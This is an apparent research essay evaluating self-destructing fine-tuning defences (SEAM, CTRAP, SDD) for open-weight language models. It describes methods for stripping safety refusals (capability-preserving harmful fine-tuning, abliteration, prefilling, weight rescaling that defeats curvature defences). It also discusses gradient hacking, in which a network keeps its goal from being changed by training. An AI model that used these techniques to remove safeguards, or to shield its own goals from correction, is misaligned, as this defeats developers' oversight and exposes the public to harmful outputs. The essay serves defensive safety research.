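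In the same test, the attack at 0.00008 left the protected model with a harmfulness score of 0.0 and a capability score of 37.3. An intact model that refuses gets about 5 from this classifier, so a score of zero probably means that the protected model's written answers had broken down. A model can still do fairly well on multiple-choice tests when it can no longer write a usable paragraph. If that happened here, a threshold of 30 on the capability score somewhat overstates what an attacker would gain, and the same may be true of the Llama 3.1 result.

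SEAM can also cause the collapse with other ordinary training data. When Wang and colleagues replaced Alpaca with 4,000 mathematics questions from the MathQA dataset, capability still fell to 26.3 at 0.0001 and 25.4 at 0.0002. None of the four capability tests is primarily about mathematics, so the collapse evidently affected abilities that the defence's ordinary data hardly covered.

### CTRAP without a capability test

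The *CTRAP* preprint reports attacks that fine-tuned three models on 100 to 500 harmful examples, with 20 passes through the data. In the table, harmfulness is the percentage of prompt-and-answer pairs that a moderation model flags.

| Harmful examples | Gemma 2: undefended | Gemma 2: CTRAP | Llama 2: undefended | Llama 2: CTRAP | Qwen2: undefended | Qwen2: CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
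| 200 | 22.6 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 43.8 | 2.5 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 44.0 | 12.8 | 30.6 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 65.5 | 11.3 | 52.6 | 30.7 | 36.7 | 1.6 |

CTRAP kept harmfulness very low on Qwen2 and fairly low on Gemma 2. On Llama 2 it worked well up to 300 examples, but after 500 the harmfulness score was more than half that of the undefended model.

This rise counts against the claim that the trap causes a collapse. More examples also meant more training steps, up to 1,000, so the collapse should have been deepest at the end. Yet CTRAP's score on Llama 2 more than doubled between 400 and 500 examples. If the model had only been repeating "error", the moderation model would have had almost nothing to flag, and the score should have stayed low or fallen, as SEAM's did on Llama 2. The preprint also gives a score based on the answers alone, which reached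 23.0, compared with 41.9 for the undefended model. A good many answers were therefore still readable and harmful, so the rise wasn't just the moderation model flagging harmful prompts that had meaningless answers.

The preprint doesn't include a capability test, so it can't show whether the attacked models had partly collapsed. Its sample answers full of "error" show that harmful fine-tuning can trigger the collapse, but not how often it does.

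The preprint's mixed-data attacks don't fill this gap. In these, the attacker hides harmful examples among sentences from SST2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. With 25% harmful data, CTRAP kept harmfulness at 5.0 or below on all three models, while the undefended models scored between 21.8 and 30.2. Accuracy on the film reviews would have been an easy sign of whether the attacked models still worked, but the preprint reports only their harmfulness. On Llama 2, an anchoring defence called Booster scored 3.9, slightly better than CTRAP's 5.0. Booster has no trap, so a low harmfulness score in this test isn't evidence of collapse.

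Poorly chosen settings can also remove nearly all of CTRAP's protection. The worst settings tested gave a harmfulness score of 12.2 after an attack with 100 examples. The default scores in that experiment match the preprint's Llama 2 results, so the relevant comparison is with undefended Llama 2, which scored 13.0 after the same attack.

### SDD without a control

Chen and colleagues did measure general ability after an attack. They fine-tuned SDD-protected Llama 2 models on harmful examples from AdvBench, another public collection, and tested them on MMLU and OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. The Llama 2 base model has had only its original training, while the chat model has also had instruction and safety training.

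| Model | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Base Llama 2, undefended and unattacked | 38.9 | 31.4 |
| Base Llama 2 with SDD, before the attack | 45.8 | 31.8 |
| Base Llama 2 with SDD, after the attack | 25.8 | 13.4 |
| Llama 2 chat, undefended and unattacked | 46.4 | 33.4 |
| Llama 2 chat with SDD, before the attack | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| Llama 2 chat with SDD, after the attack | 29.3 | 13.8 |

On MMLU, the attacked base model did no better than guessing, and the chat model lost about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues report the base model's loss as 33%, but they calculate it from the undefended model's score. The loss is 44% when calculated from the SDD model's score before the attack.

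The table doesn't include an undefended model put through the same attack, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from SDD and how much from the training itself. Wang and colleagues' undefended Llama 2 kept nearly all its ability under their attacks, which makes it plausible that SDD was responsible. But the two teams used different harmful data and possibly different training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

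SDD's harmfulness results are good but come from small attacks. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples and measured the share of answers that received the worst possible harm rating. The share was 50.0%, 80.3% and 80.0% for the undefended chat model, and zero in all three cases with SDD. They caution that some of the SDD model's answers may still have been harmful without getting the worst rating.

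After the attacks, the share for the base model was between 15.1% and 21.2% with SDD and between 43.3% and 56.7% without it. With SDD, the share was already 15.1% before any attack, so fine-tuning barely changed it. These percentages seem to come from a test of only about 30 prompts (5 out of 33 is 15.15%, for example). If so, the difference between 18.1% and 21.2% is a single answer.

Chen and colleagues also report that SDD held up against an attacker with 20 times as much data and worked on two other models, Phi-2 and GLM-3. In their sample answers, an attacked SDD model still responded to simple harmful requests with irrelevant text. This suggests that some of SDD's protection comes not from a loss of ability but from the irrelevant answers surviving the attack, much as SEAM's refusals survive weak attacks.

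### Does harmless fine-tuning set off the collapse?

The developers' tests showed almost no sign that ordinary customers would trigger the collapse by accident. The table shows accuracy after harmless fine-tuning on three common tasks. The SEAM results are for Llama 2, and the CTRAP results are averages over its three models.

| Task | Undefended (SEAM test) | SEAM | Undefended (CTRAP test) | CTRAP |
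|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.0 | 94.4 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| AG News (news topics) | 90.0 | 89.7 | 85.6 | 84.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 18.8 | 17.3 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

The average for CTRAP includes opposite results in mathematics, where Qwen2 scored 3 points lower than its undefended version and Gemma 2 scored about 3 points higher. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned SEAM on mathematics and logic, medicine, and law and politics, and it scored within 1.4 points of the undefended model in each. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned SDD models on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and their MMLU scores rose slightly.

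The clearest comparison of harmless and harmful data is in SEAM's mixed-data test. At the same learning rate, the protected Llama 2's capability was 51.5 after training on Alpaca alone, with no harmful examples, and 42.7 after training on purely harmful data, so the data made the difference. However, SEAM's training uses Alpaca to represent ordinary ability, so Alpaca is the dataset least likely to set off the collapse. The learning rate was also too low for a full collapse, so the comparison can't show whether harmless data would still be safe at a higher one.

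SEAM didn't collapse when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on helpful answers to 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which seem more likely than other harmless prompts to trigger a collapse. Its capability score rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and the share of safe prompts it wrongly refused fell from 16% to 8%. It still refused 98% of unsafe prompts, compared with 90% for the undefended model after the same training. This result is useful for adapting models to fields such as medicine or security. But the training used LoRA, which didn't cause a collapse even with harmful data, so it wasn't a very demanding test of whether harmless training can cause one.

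These tests also don't cover the largest legitimate uses, such as teaching a model a new language or technical field, which can take far more than a few hundred or a few thousand examples. SEAM's collapse depends on the total amount of harmful training, so a long harmless run that happens to move the parameters partly in a harmful direction might eventually damage the model noticeably.

The defence can also make a model less capable before users do any fine-tuning. With SEAM, Llama 2 lost less than a point, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 61.5 to 55.2, losing about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained their own versions of SEAM and TAR and found that these generally made models worse at following ordinary Alpaca instructions. They used different training data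 and ran SEAM's training for 2,000 steps instead of 500, so their setup might explain some of the decline.

### A longer attack by independent researchers

Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP, SDD and four anchoring defences against an attacker who keeps training. They applied all six to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). They then fine-tuned each protected model with LoRA for three passes through 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples. Counting repeats, that is 27,000 harmful examples, compared with 1,000 in SEAM's standard test and at most 10,000 in CTRAP's.

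They ran each attack at three learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, and measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points during training. For comparison, they put undefended models through the same training. Harmfulness was the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 new prompts, and capability was the average accuracy on 600 questions from the same four tests that Wang and colleagues used. Both measures ranged from 0 to 1.

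Harmfulness rose in all 72 attacks on protected models, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). It usually rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as in the undefended model. So these defences often delayed the increase very little, and most had failed before the attack became unusually long.

A rise in harmfulness doesn't by itself mean that CTRAP or SDD failed, because the model may also have become useless. But StrongREJECT also rates how specific and convincing an answer is, so a model that writes nonsense should score close to zero. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. The CTRAP and SDD models gave harmful answers about as useful as the undefended model's, so they can't have collapsed as their designers intended.

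On Zephyr, the same learning rate raised the CTRAP model's harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521, while capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. The attacked model lost a little less than a quarter of its advantage over guessing, which is far from the functional inertness that the *CTRAP* preprint describes. This is a clear success for the attacker by Wang and colleagues' standard. The attack would narrowly fail under Hossain and colleagues' stricter rule, which allows a loss of no more than a tenth of the original capability, although they apply that rule to a different test. The trap may have done some damage, but too little to stop most people from using the model. The defence seems to have reduced capability more than the attack did, since the undefended Zephyr started at 0.664.

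The most complete collapse that Zloczower and colleagues describe happened to a model defended with VAA, which isn't designed to cause one. VAA is an anchoring defence that trains a model to keep refusing when its parameters shift, with extra attention to the refusals it is most likely to forget. On Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, the defended model's capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which is about the level of guessing. Its harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then dropped to 0.241. On Zephyr, VAA was the only defence to keep harmfulness low throughout, never above 0.069, but the model's capability was only 0.425 even before the attack. A loss of capability under harmful training therefore doesn't prove that a deliberate trap has worked, because it can also happen when a defence leaves a model fragile.

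These results may not be the final verdict on CTRAP. Its designers assumed that a company controls the training settings, and their own attacks used a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the highest rate here. Harmfulness also rose at the lower rates, but the most striking figures come from the highest. Zloczower and colleagues also chose the settings for SDD and three of the anchoring defences using a validation test, while for CTRAP they took the last version saved before training stopped. CTRAP depends heavily on its settings, so more careful tuning might have improved its results.

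The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Each attack used only one random seed, one dataset and one training objective. With 600 questions, the capability score has a sampling error of about two points, so CTRAP's score on Zephyr probably did fall, but by an uncertain amount. The study also used the same questions to help select the settings for four of the defences. These problems could change individual results, but they are unlikely to explain why six defences ended up level with an undefended Llama 3.1.

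Hossain and colleagues similarly found that the broader class of defences developers build in before release largely failed. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, searching for effective training settings for each combination of model and attack. Their result supports testing over many settings instead of one, though it isn't specific evidence about collapse.

SEAM has the best evidence of a real collapse, but it was not among the six defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested. Kuo and colleagues did train SEAM independently, but their main results concern gradient-free attacks, which involve no harmful fine-tuning. Most of the evidence that harmful fine-tuning reliably triggers SEAM's collapse therefore still comes from its developers.

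## Can harmful behaviour be recovered without the collapse?

SEAM degrades the model when an attacker follows the harmful gradient, but an attacker can also move the parameters in other directions. In the earlier two-parameter example, the benign gradient was (1, 0) and the harmful gradient was (−1, 1.73), and a step that lowered the harmful loss as fast as possible also raised the benign loss. If the attacker instead subtracts 0.01 × (0.5, 1) from the parameters, the harmful loss falls by about 0.012 and the benign loss by 0.005, so the model becomes more harmful and slightly more capable. However, for the same distance moved, the harmful loss falls a little over half as much as it would under direct harmful training.

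If neither gradient is zero, a small step can lower two losses at once unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With more than two losses, a small step can lower them all unless some weighted sum of the gradients, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight, is zero. For example, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) add up to zero, so a small step that lowers two of the three losses must raise the third. A defender could therefore prevent any small step from lowering all the losses without making any pair of gradients exactly opposite. But in a model with 7 billion parameters, the weighted sum would have to be zero in all 7 billion entries.

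The harmful and benign gradients in SEAM don't seem to come close to exact opposition, which would put them 180 degrees apart. Wang and colleagues report that they are more than 90 degrees apart when projected onto a plane.

There is also reason to think that a harmful and capable version of a protected model exists. Attacks on the undefended Llama 2 produced a harmful and capable model. SEAM changes the values of Llama 2's parameters but not its design, so the protected model's parameters could still be set to the attacked model's values. A self-destructing model can only make such settings hard to reach. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that safety training in general suppresses behaviour without erasing the ability behind it.

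How hard is a practical question. The gradients change as the model moves, so a good first step doesn't guarantee a good route.

### Attacks that try to preserve ability

Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on Llama 2 that take account of the defence. In the most relevant one, the attacker trains the model to give harmful answers and adds a benign objective, which trains it to give good ordinary answers at the same time. The table shows the results as the benign objective gets more weight.

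| Weight of benign objective | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.01 | 78.5 | 51.8 | 5.5 | 42.9 |
| 0.05 | 75.5 | 52.2 | 5.5 | 43.8 |
| 0.10 | 69.7 | 52.9 | 9.1 | 43.3 |
| 0.20 | 65.7 | 52.9 | 9.4 | 44.6 |

None of these attacks succeeded by the team's standard, but the last one came close to the harmfulness threshold of 10. Putting more weight on ordinary answers made the attack less effective on the undefended model, but on the protected model it tripled harmfulness and slightly raised capability, as the geometry would suggest. The table stops at a weight of 0.20, where the harmful objective still dominates, so it doesn't show whether a more balanced attack would cross the threshold.

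The trend may not be reliable, however, because SEAM's last four harmfulness scores are almost identical to those in the paper's test of mixed harmful and harmless data, which were 5.5, 5.5, 9.1 and 9.5. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

A bigger limitation is that the attack in this test was too weak to cause a collapse even without the benign objective. The test therefore doesn't show whether a benign objective would prevent the collapse in a stronger attack, where an attacker would need it most.

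In another test, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the harmful gradient. The model still collapsed under the stronger attack, with capability between 24.3 and 25.8 and harmfulness no higher than 1.8. They conclude that the defence responds to the overall push toward harmful behaviour and doesn't need a precise gradient. That seems right, but adding noise isn't a good way to look for a way to recover harmful behaviour without the collapse, because the noise averages out over many steps and the model still drifts along the harmful gradient.

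The paper also tests an attack that freezes the network's middle layers, which researchers often consider the most important for behaviour such as refusal. This delayed the damage to capability, which was 37.3 at the second-highest learning rate, compared with 25.8 after the ordinary attack. However, harmfulness never rose above 6.7. For the undefended model, the paper repeats the scores from the ordinary attack, so it is unclear how much freezing these layers would weaken an attack on any model.

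The remaining attack was meant to undo the defence directly by training the harmful and benign gradients to agree while training the model on harmful answers. It seems to have backfired. At the middle of the five learning rates, the model collapsed to 25.6, compared with 39.3 after the ordinary attack. The highest harmfulness score was 8.2, at a lower learning rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the loss landscape is too irregular for an attacker to retrace the defence's training path. They tried only one strength for this attack.

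These results are reasonable evidence that obvious adjustments don't defeat SEAM on Llama 2. The team didn't report the same tests on the newer Llama models, where two ordinary attacks had already narrowly met the team's standard for success. The results also don't show how SEAM would fare against attacks that aim at a specific harmful task while preserving the model's abilities, or whether it works on very large models.

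### Independent tests

*One Step to the Side* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It argues that developers have tested their defences against attackers who only want a harmful model, whereas real attackers also want a capable one. Its main attack therefore adds an objective that preserves capability, the same general idea that Wang and colleagues tested. A second attack is designed to move the model's parameters out of the region around their released values where the defence works. Zloczower and colleagues report that these attacks defeated every defence they evaluated, including anchoring and self-destructing ones.

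Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, writes that gradient-free and capability-preserving attacks break TAR and SEAM, citing Kuo and colleagues and *One Step to the Side*. Kuo and colleagues did test both defences. *One Step to the Side* includes SEAM in its survey of fifteen defences, but its claim covers only the defences it evaluated. The revised version, *A Few Steps Further*, didn't test SEAM, and its attacks used only a harmful objective, so they don't show what a capability-preserving objective adds. Russinovich's claim about SEAM is much better supported for gradient-free attacks than for capability-preserving ones.

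Kuo and colleagues also attacked SEAM by fine-tuning a protected 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mostly harmless data with a minority of harmful examples. The model then gave harmful answers to 73.4% of test prompts, compared with 76.6% for an undefended model. In the test by Wang and colleagues, mixed data had raised the protected Llama 2's harmfulness score to only 9.5.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different models, judges and data to train the defence. Kuo and colleagues also don't report capability after this attack, so we can't confirm that it succeeded by the joint standard. The harmless examples may have helped the model keep its abilities, as they did in the earlier test. Their result still suggests that SEAM's protection may not carry over well to other models and training data.

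Hossain and colleagues tested SDD independently and measured capability as well as harmfulness. They applied seven defences, of which only SDD was self-destructing, to three models with 8 billion parameters. Even under their strict limit on lost capability, the SDD versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B came within 0.04 of the undefended models' average harmfulness after malicious attacks. The undefended Llama averaged 0.85 on StrongREJECT, so the SDD version must have averaged at least 0.81.

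This is strong evidence against SDD on these two models. The attacks were not designed to get around SDD, but searching through their settings was enough to find harmful models that had kept most of their ability. The collapse that Chen and colleagues measured on Llama 2 may be real, but it seems to depend on how the attacker trains. However, Hossain and colleagues used their own implementation of SDD with the original default settings, which may not suit newer models.

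### Repairing a collapsed model

An attacker who triggers the collapse could also try to reverse it. Wang and colleagues took a SEAM-protected Llama 2 that had collapsed to a capability score of 24.5 and trained it further for 50 passes through 10,000 examples. They tried ordinary data, harmful data and an even mixture of the two.

| Model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack, undefended | 5.0 | 51.6 |
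| After the collapse | 0.0 | 24.5 |
| Repaired with ordinary data | 0.0 | 25.5 |
| Repaired with harmful data | 0.1 | 24.9 |
| Repaired with mixed data | 0.1 | 25.8 |

None of the repairs raised capability meaningfully above chance. Wang and colleagues put the cost of repair at 50 times that of the attack, although the repair processed about 500 times as many examples. They suggest a full repair might cost about as much as training a model from scratch.

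The experiment doesn't really establish that. It used one training recipe on one collapsed model, and 10,000 examples are too few to teach a language model everything it needs, so the repair could work only if much of the original ability was still there and easy to restore. The results show that this recipe couldn't restore it. A different recipe, or far more ordinary text, might still do so with much less compute than full training.

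Repair also matters less to the attacker because the original download is still intact. Repair would be more useful for a partly damaged model, such as the protected Llama 3.1 that became slightly harmful but lost much of its ability. If ordinary training restored some of that ability without bringing back the refusals, the attacker would have a much better model. Wang and colleagues tested repair only after a complete collapse.

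### Removing refusals without training

Harmful fine-tuning often doesn't teach a model anything new. A model trained on a large part of the internet already contains a lot of information that it normally refuses to explain, so an attacker may only need to stop the refusals. Gradient-free attacks do this without training the model on harmful answers.

One such attack is abliteration, which edits the model's parameters. Earlier research found that refusal in many chat models depends heavily on one direction in their internal activations, and that models mostly stop refusing when this direction is removed. Another is prefilling, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The attacker writes the beginning of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

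SEAM links the collapse to steps along the harmful gradient, and these attacks don't take such steps. Abliteration changes the parameters, so it could still damage a model's abilities, but SEAM gives no particular reason to expect this. In the paper's appendix, abliteration succeeded on 98% of harmful prompts against the SEAM-protected Llama 2, practically the same as the 99% against the undefended one.

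Kuo and colleagues found much the same on Llama 3.1. The table shows the percentage of prompts from three public collections that received a harmful answer.

| Prompts | Undefended | Undefended, abliterated | SEAM | SEAM, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 | 85 | 2 | 73 |
| AdvBench | 5 | 97 | 0 | 96 |
| HarmBench | 7 | 97 | 1 | 93 |

The figures after abliteration somewhat favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently edited versions of each model and counted a prompt as a success if any version gave a harmful answer. With SEAM, a randomly chosen edit succeeded on only 4% of BeaverTails prompts, but the best edit, chosen in advance using a separate set of prompts, succeeded on 58%. The 58% figure is fairer for an attacker who wants one model to use or share.

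The edited model also kept nearly all its ability and showed no sign of a collapse. With a single edit chosen in advance, the SEAM model's MMLU score fell from 63.0 to 61.5, and its answers to ordinary instructions matched the reference answers slightly better than before. The undefended model's score fell by a similar amount, from 68.0 to 67.0.

Prefilling was much weaker on this model, succeeding on 6% to 10% of prompts with SEAM. It worked better on some smaller models. On a protected Qwen model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, it raised the success rate from 1% to 34%. On a protected 3-billion-parameter Llama, abliteration alone reached 41%, and adding prefilling raised that to 80%.

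TAR, the anchoring defence, resisted abliteration better on BeaverTails, where the attack raised the success rate from 5% to 26%. But the TAR model scored only 47.4 on MMLU before the attack, so it had already lost much of its ability.

### Defending against the edits

Wang and colleagues reduced the success of abliteration from 98% to 36% by giving their SEAM model extra training on 500 more varied refusals. This training is meant to spread refusal over more of the answer, so that it depends less on a single direction. They used the attack's standard settings and didn't report a search like the one by Kuo and colleagues, so a more persistent attacker might do better than 36%. They also didn't report whether the combined model still collapses under harmful fine-tuning.

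Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the edit during training and raises the edited model's loss on harmful answers. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with SEAM, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 80% to 64%. Without SEAM, the rate fell from 93% to 49%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that none of the defences they tested fully solves the problem.

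*Fool's Gold* takes an approach closer to self-destruction. Russinovich assumes that the edit will succeed and trains the model to make critical mistakes afterwards when it answers hazardous requests. In a controlled test that replaced the mistakes with a harmless marker phrase, the model produced the phrase in 0.55% of answers before the edit and 99.98% after it. This shows that a developer can tie a specific behaviour to a gradient-free attack, which SEAM doesn't attempt.

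On hazardous requests, the method met its targets on seven of eight models. For those seven, 51% to 90% of the edited model's answers contained a mistake that a judge model rated as fatal to the procedure. But an attacker can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. Combining 64 answers recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts on one model and 62.5% on another. The edited models keep their ordinary abilities, so their failure is narrower than SEAM's collapse.

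Gradient-free attacks can only bring out what the model already knows. If a developer had kept dangerous specialist knowledge out of the original training data, an attacker would have to supply it, usually by further training. A self-destructing model might still be useful there. But the tests of SEAM, CTRAP and SDD mostly measure whether a model will answer general harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about attempts to teach it something new.

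### A limit on defences that slow training

A mathematical result in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) limits a related kind of defence, which slows training by increasing the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes). High curvature forces an attacker to use a low learning rate, because larger steps overshoot.

For example, suppose a model outputs the product of two parameters, a and b, and the loss is the squared error. With a = 1 and b = 2, the output is 2. With a = 1,000 and b = 0.002, the output is the same, but the curvature with respect to b is a million times as high. If only b is trained, gradient descent converges only when the learning rate is below 1 in the first version and below 0.000001 in the second. In a large network, a rate that low would leave most of the other parameters almost unchanged.

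Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef on this principle. It makes some weights very large and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs. At high enough strengths, the protected Llama 3.1 broke down under attack at every learning rate they tested, and the defence hardly changed the model's performance before the attack. The effect doesn't depend on the training data being harmful, so it should also obstruct legitimate fine-tuning.

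They then prove that an attacker can undo this. Let M be the largest factor by which any layer's weights can stretch an input, and let n be the number of layers. By adding at most (k − 1) × n layers, the attacker can reduce M to its k-th root without changing what the model does. If M is 1,000,000, doubling the number of layers reduces it to 1,000, and tripling it reduces it to 100. The model's size grows only in proportion to k, so the attacker can cancel a huge increase in curvature with a fairly modest increase in size.

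A companion theorem generalises the result. Under standard assumptions about the network and its data, large weights are the only way to raise the curvature without limit while keeping the model's behaviour the same. Any defence that relies on unlimited curvature is therefore open to this attack. The paper concludes that future defences will have to do something other than control the speed of training.

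Self-destruction works differently, at least in principle, because it doesn't depend on harmful training being slow. Removing excess curvature would help the attacker train faster, but faster training could bring the collapse sooner. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an attacker can avoid a collapse with little compute.

It is more relevant to SEAM's unlearning loss, which raises the harmful loss so that the attacker needs more steps. Rosati and colleagues discuss this strategy separately, as an attempt to increase the distance the attacker has to travel, and say that previous methods of this kind have been ineffective. But that is a judgement about past experiments, which the theorem doesn't prove.

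Their work also points to a weakness, which they don't discuss, in using the angle between gradients as a defence. Two versions of a model can behave identically and still have different gradients. Suppose an attacker rewrites the earlier two-parameter model so that the first entry of each gradient is a tenth as large. The benign gradient becomes (0.1, 0) and the harmful one (−0.1, 1.73), which puts them almost at right angles, with a cosine of about −0.06 instead of −0.5. The benign loss then initially rises by only 0.003 for each unit the harmful loss falls, compared with 0.25 before. Partly opposite gradients can become almost perpendicular in this way, although exactly opposite ones would stay opposite after any such rescaling. The example doesn't show how to find a rescaling that helps the attacker in a real network.

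More generally, an attacker can change the weights in a direction at right angles to the benign gradient, where a small step leaves the benign loss almost unchanged. If c is the cosine between the harmful and benign gradients, the harmful loss can still fall along the best of these directions at √(1 − c²) times its maximum rate. This is 44% of the maximum when the cosine is −0.9 and 14% when it is −0.99, so strongly opposed gradients slow this attack but don't prevent it.

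Preserving more abilities doesn't constrain the attacker much more. Suppose an attacker wants to preserve 1,000 abilities, each with its own benign gradient. Keeping each update at right angles to all of those gradients rules out at most 1,000 of the 7 billion dimensions in a 7-billion-parameter model. To prevent every such update from training the harmful behaviour, the defender would have to make the harmful gradient an exact linear combination of the 1,000 benign gradients. This would also have to hold for other harmful datasets and at later points in the attack.

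But the argument applies only to small steps. Over a longer distance, the benign loss can still rise, as it did in the earlier toy model. A defender could try to exploit this by making ordinary ability fragile in every direction that lowers the harmful loss. SEAM's self-destructive loss measures only the angle between the two gradients, so it doesn't train for this directly.

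## Do these models show what the fail-hard argument describes?

These models match the fail-hard argument only in part. SEAM shows that developers can set a network's weights so that training it toward one behaviour ruins unrelated abilities, and the argument needs roughly this kind of link. But in the argument, the link stops training from changing the network's goal, whereas SEAM's collapse doesn't stop training and destroys the model's refusals along with everything else.

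| | Fail-hard network (hypothetical) | SEAM and CTRAP | MLAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the protection is for | The network's own goal | Refusals that the developer chose | Keeping one task hard to learn |
| Who installs it | The network, during training | The developer, before release | The developer, before release |
| What sets it off | A check that finds the goal has changed | Weight changes in roughly the harmful direction | Training on the blocked task |
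| What fails | The task the trainers are working on | General ability | Learning of the blocked task |
| Which loss shows the failure | The one the trainers minimise | Mainly the benign loss, which an attacker may ignore | The one the attacker minimises |
| Who bears the cost | The trainers, and the network if they discard it | The attacker, who loses one copy | The attacker, who needs more data or computing |

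Hubinger's network and SEAM have different triggers for failure. Hubinger's network checks its objective, so any change to the goal should make it fail, whatever caused the change. SEAM has no component that inspects the refusals, which correspond to the goal in Hubinger's argument. Its collapse depends on the direction in which the weights move. Abliteration moves them in a different direction, and it removed the refusals from a protected Llama 2 almost as easily as from an undefended one, without triggering the collapse.

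The outcomes differ too. The strategy in *Gradient hacking* works only if the network never fails, whereas a self-destructing model has to fail in order to defeat a strong attack. After such an attack, a SEAM model can no longer write sentences, so it neither refuses nor complies. The developer can accept this because other copies still exist and all that matters is what the attacker ends up with, but a network that was trying to preserve its own goal would have lost it.

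The protection also requires extra training, and it makes some models less capable even before anyone attacks them. A fail-hard network would ideally have neither drawback, because the threat of failure would keep training away from changes that trigger it.

### Whose loss registers the failure?

Gradient descent responds only to the loss it is minimising. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes the usual picture of gradient hacking as something inside a network changing the landscape of the trainers' loss, so that lowering this loss also serves the network's own objective. A network that fails hard is supposed to do this by making the trainers' loss rise when its goal shifts.

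When an attacker fine-tunes a SEAM model only on harmful answers, the training minimises only the harmful loss. The benign loss rises, but because it isn't part of the training objective, its rise doesn't reverse the training. The attacker discovers the damage when testing the finished model and may then give up. SEAM therefore deters a person who wants a usable model, whereas a fail-hard check has to affect the training algorithm.

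This also explains how SEAM avoids an objection that defeats most fail-hard designs. Ngo's *Thoughts on gradient hacking* and Conjecture both argue that once a check raises the training loss, gradient descent tends to weaken the check. When an attacker trains only on harmful data, the damage to ordinary tasks doesn't count toward the training loss, so it creates no pressure to remove the trap. While the developer was building the trap, a term in the developer's loss rewarded it. A network trying to protect its goal during ordinary training would have neither advantage, so SEAM's collapse is not a counterexample to the objection.

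However, the harmful loss also partly depends on general ability, because a harmful answer in good English requires grammar and vocabulary. A model that answers every question with strings of "to" and "the" almost certainly predicts harmful answers badly too. The attacker's loss is therefore probably still high after a complete collapse, though perhaps lower than at the start, because SEAM's unlearning term raises the harmful loss before release.

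A high loss turns training back only if the loss also slopes in that direction. When Wang and colleagues trained a collapsed model further on harmful data, it stayed collapsed, apparently because gradient descent got stuck. So SEAM may create an obstacle in the attacker's own loss after all, but only after the collapse, whereas Hubinger's ridge has to come before the collapse, while the goal is still intact.

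### What if training also measures ordinary ability?

Ordinary training usually does measure general performance, because its data covers many of the tasks developers want a model to do. A collapse like SEAM's would therefore raise the training loss. The geometry of the gradients suggests what would happen next, but this is an inference, not a published result.

Suppose the training loss is the harmful loss plus μ times the benign loss. In the earlier two-parameter example, the harmful gradient was (−1, 1.73) and the benign gradient was (1, 0). If μ is below 1, a small gradient step lowers the harmful loss and raises the benign loss, as in a purely harmful attack. If μ is above 4, the step lowers the benign loss and raises the harmful loss, so training strengthens the refusals. If μ is between 1 and 4, both losses fall.

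The fail-hard argument says that the need to preserve performance pushes the protected behaviour back into place. This happens only when μ is above 4. When μ is between 1 and 4, training avoids the collapse but still makes the model more harmful.

This middle range narrows as the gradients become more opposed. Its upper limit is 1/c² times its lower limit, where c is the cosine between the gradients. The ratio is 4 at a cosine of −0.5 and about 1.2 at −0.9. At −1 the range disappears, and no choice of μ lets a small step lower both losses. SEAM trains the cosine toward −1, so it moves the model toward the condition a fail-hard network would need, but there is no sign that it gets very close.

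Over a longer run, the result depends on the shape of the losses. The table gives the values at which training settles in the earlier toy model, where each loss is half the squared distance from its own best point.

| Weight on benign loss (μ) | Final harmful loss | Final benign loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 0.14 |

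Including the benign loss with equal weight removes most of the damage to ordinary ability. With a weight of 2, both losses end lower than they began. With a weight of 4, the model becomes better at ordinary tasks and less harmful than it was at the start.

The toy model exaggerates the conflict because no setting of its two parameters minimizes both losses. A real protected model probably has settings that make it both harmful and capable. Long training on both losses could reach them unless a ridge in the combined loss blocked it. The earlier example with a check tied to general ability had such a ridge, but SEAM's training isn't designed to create one.

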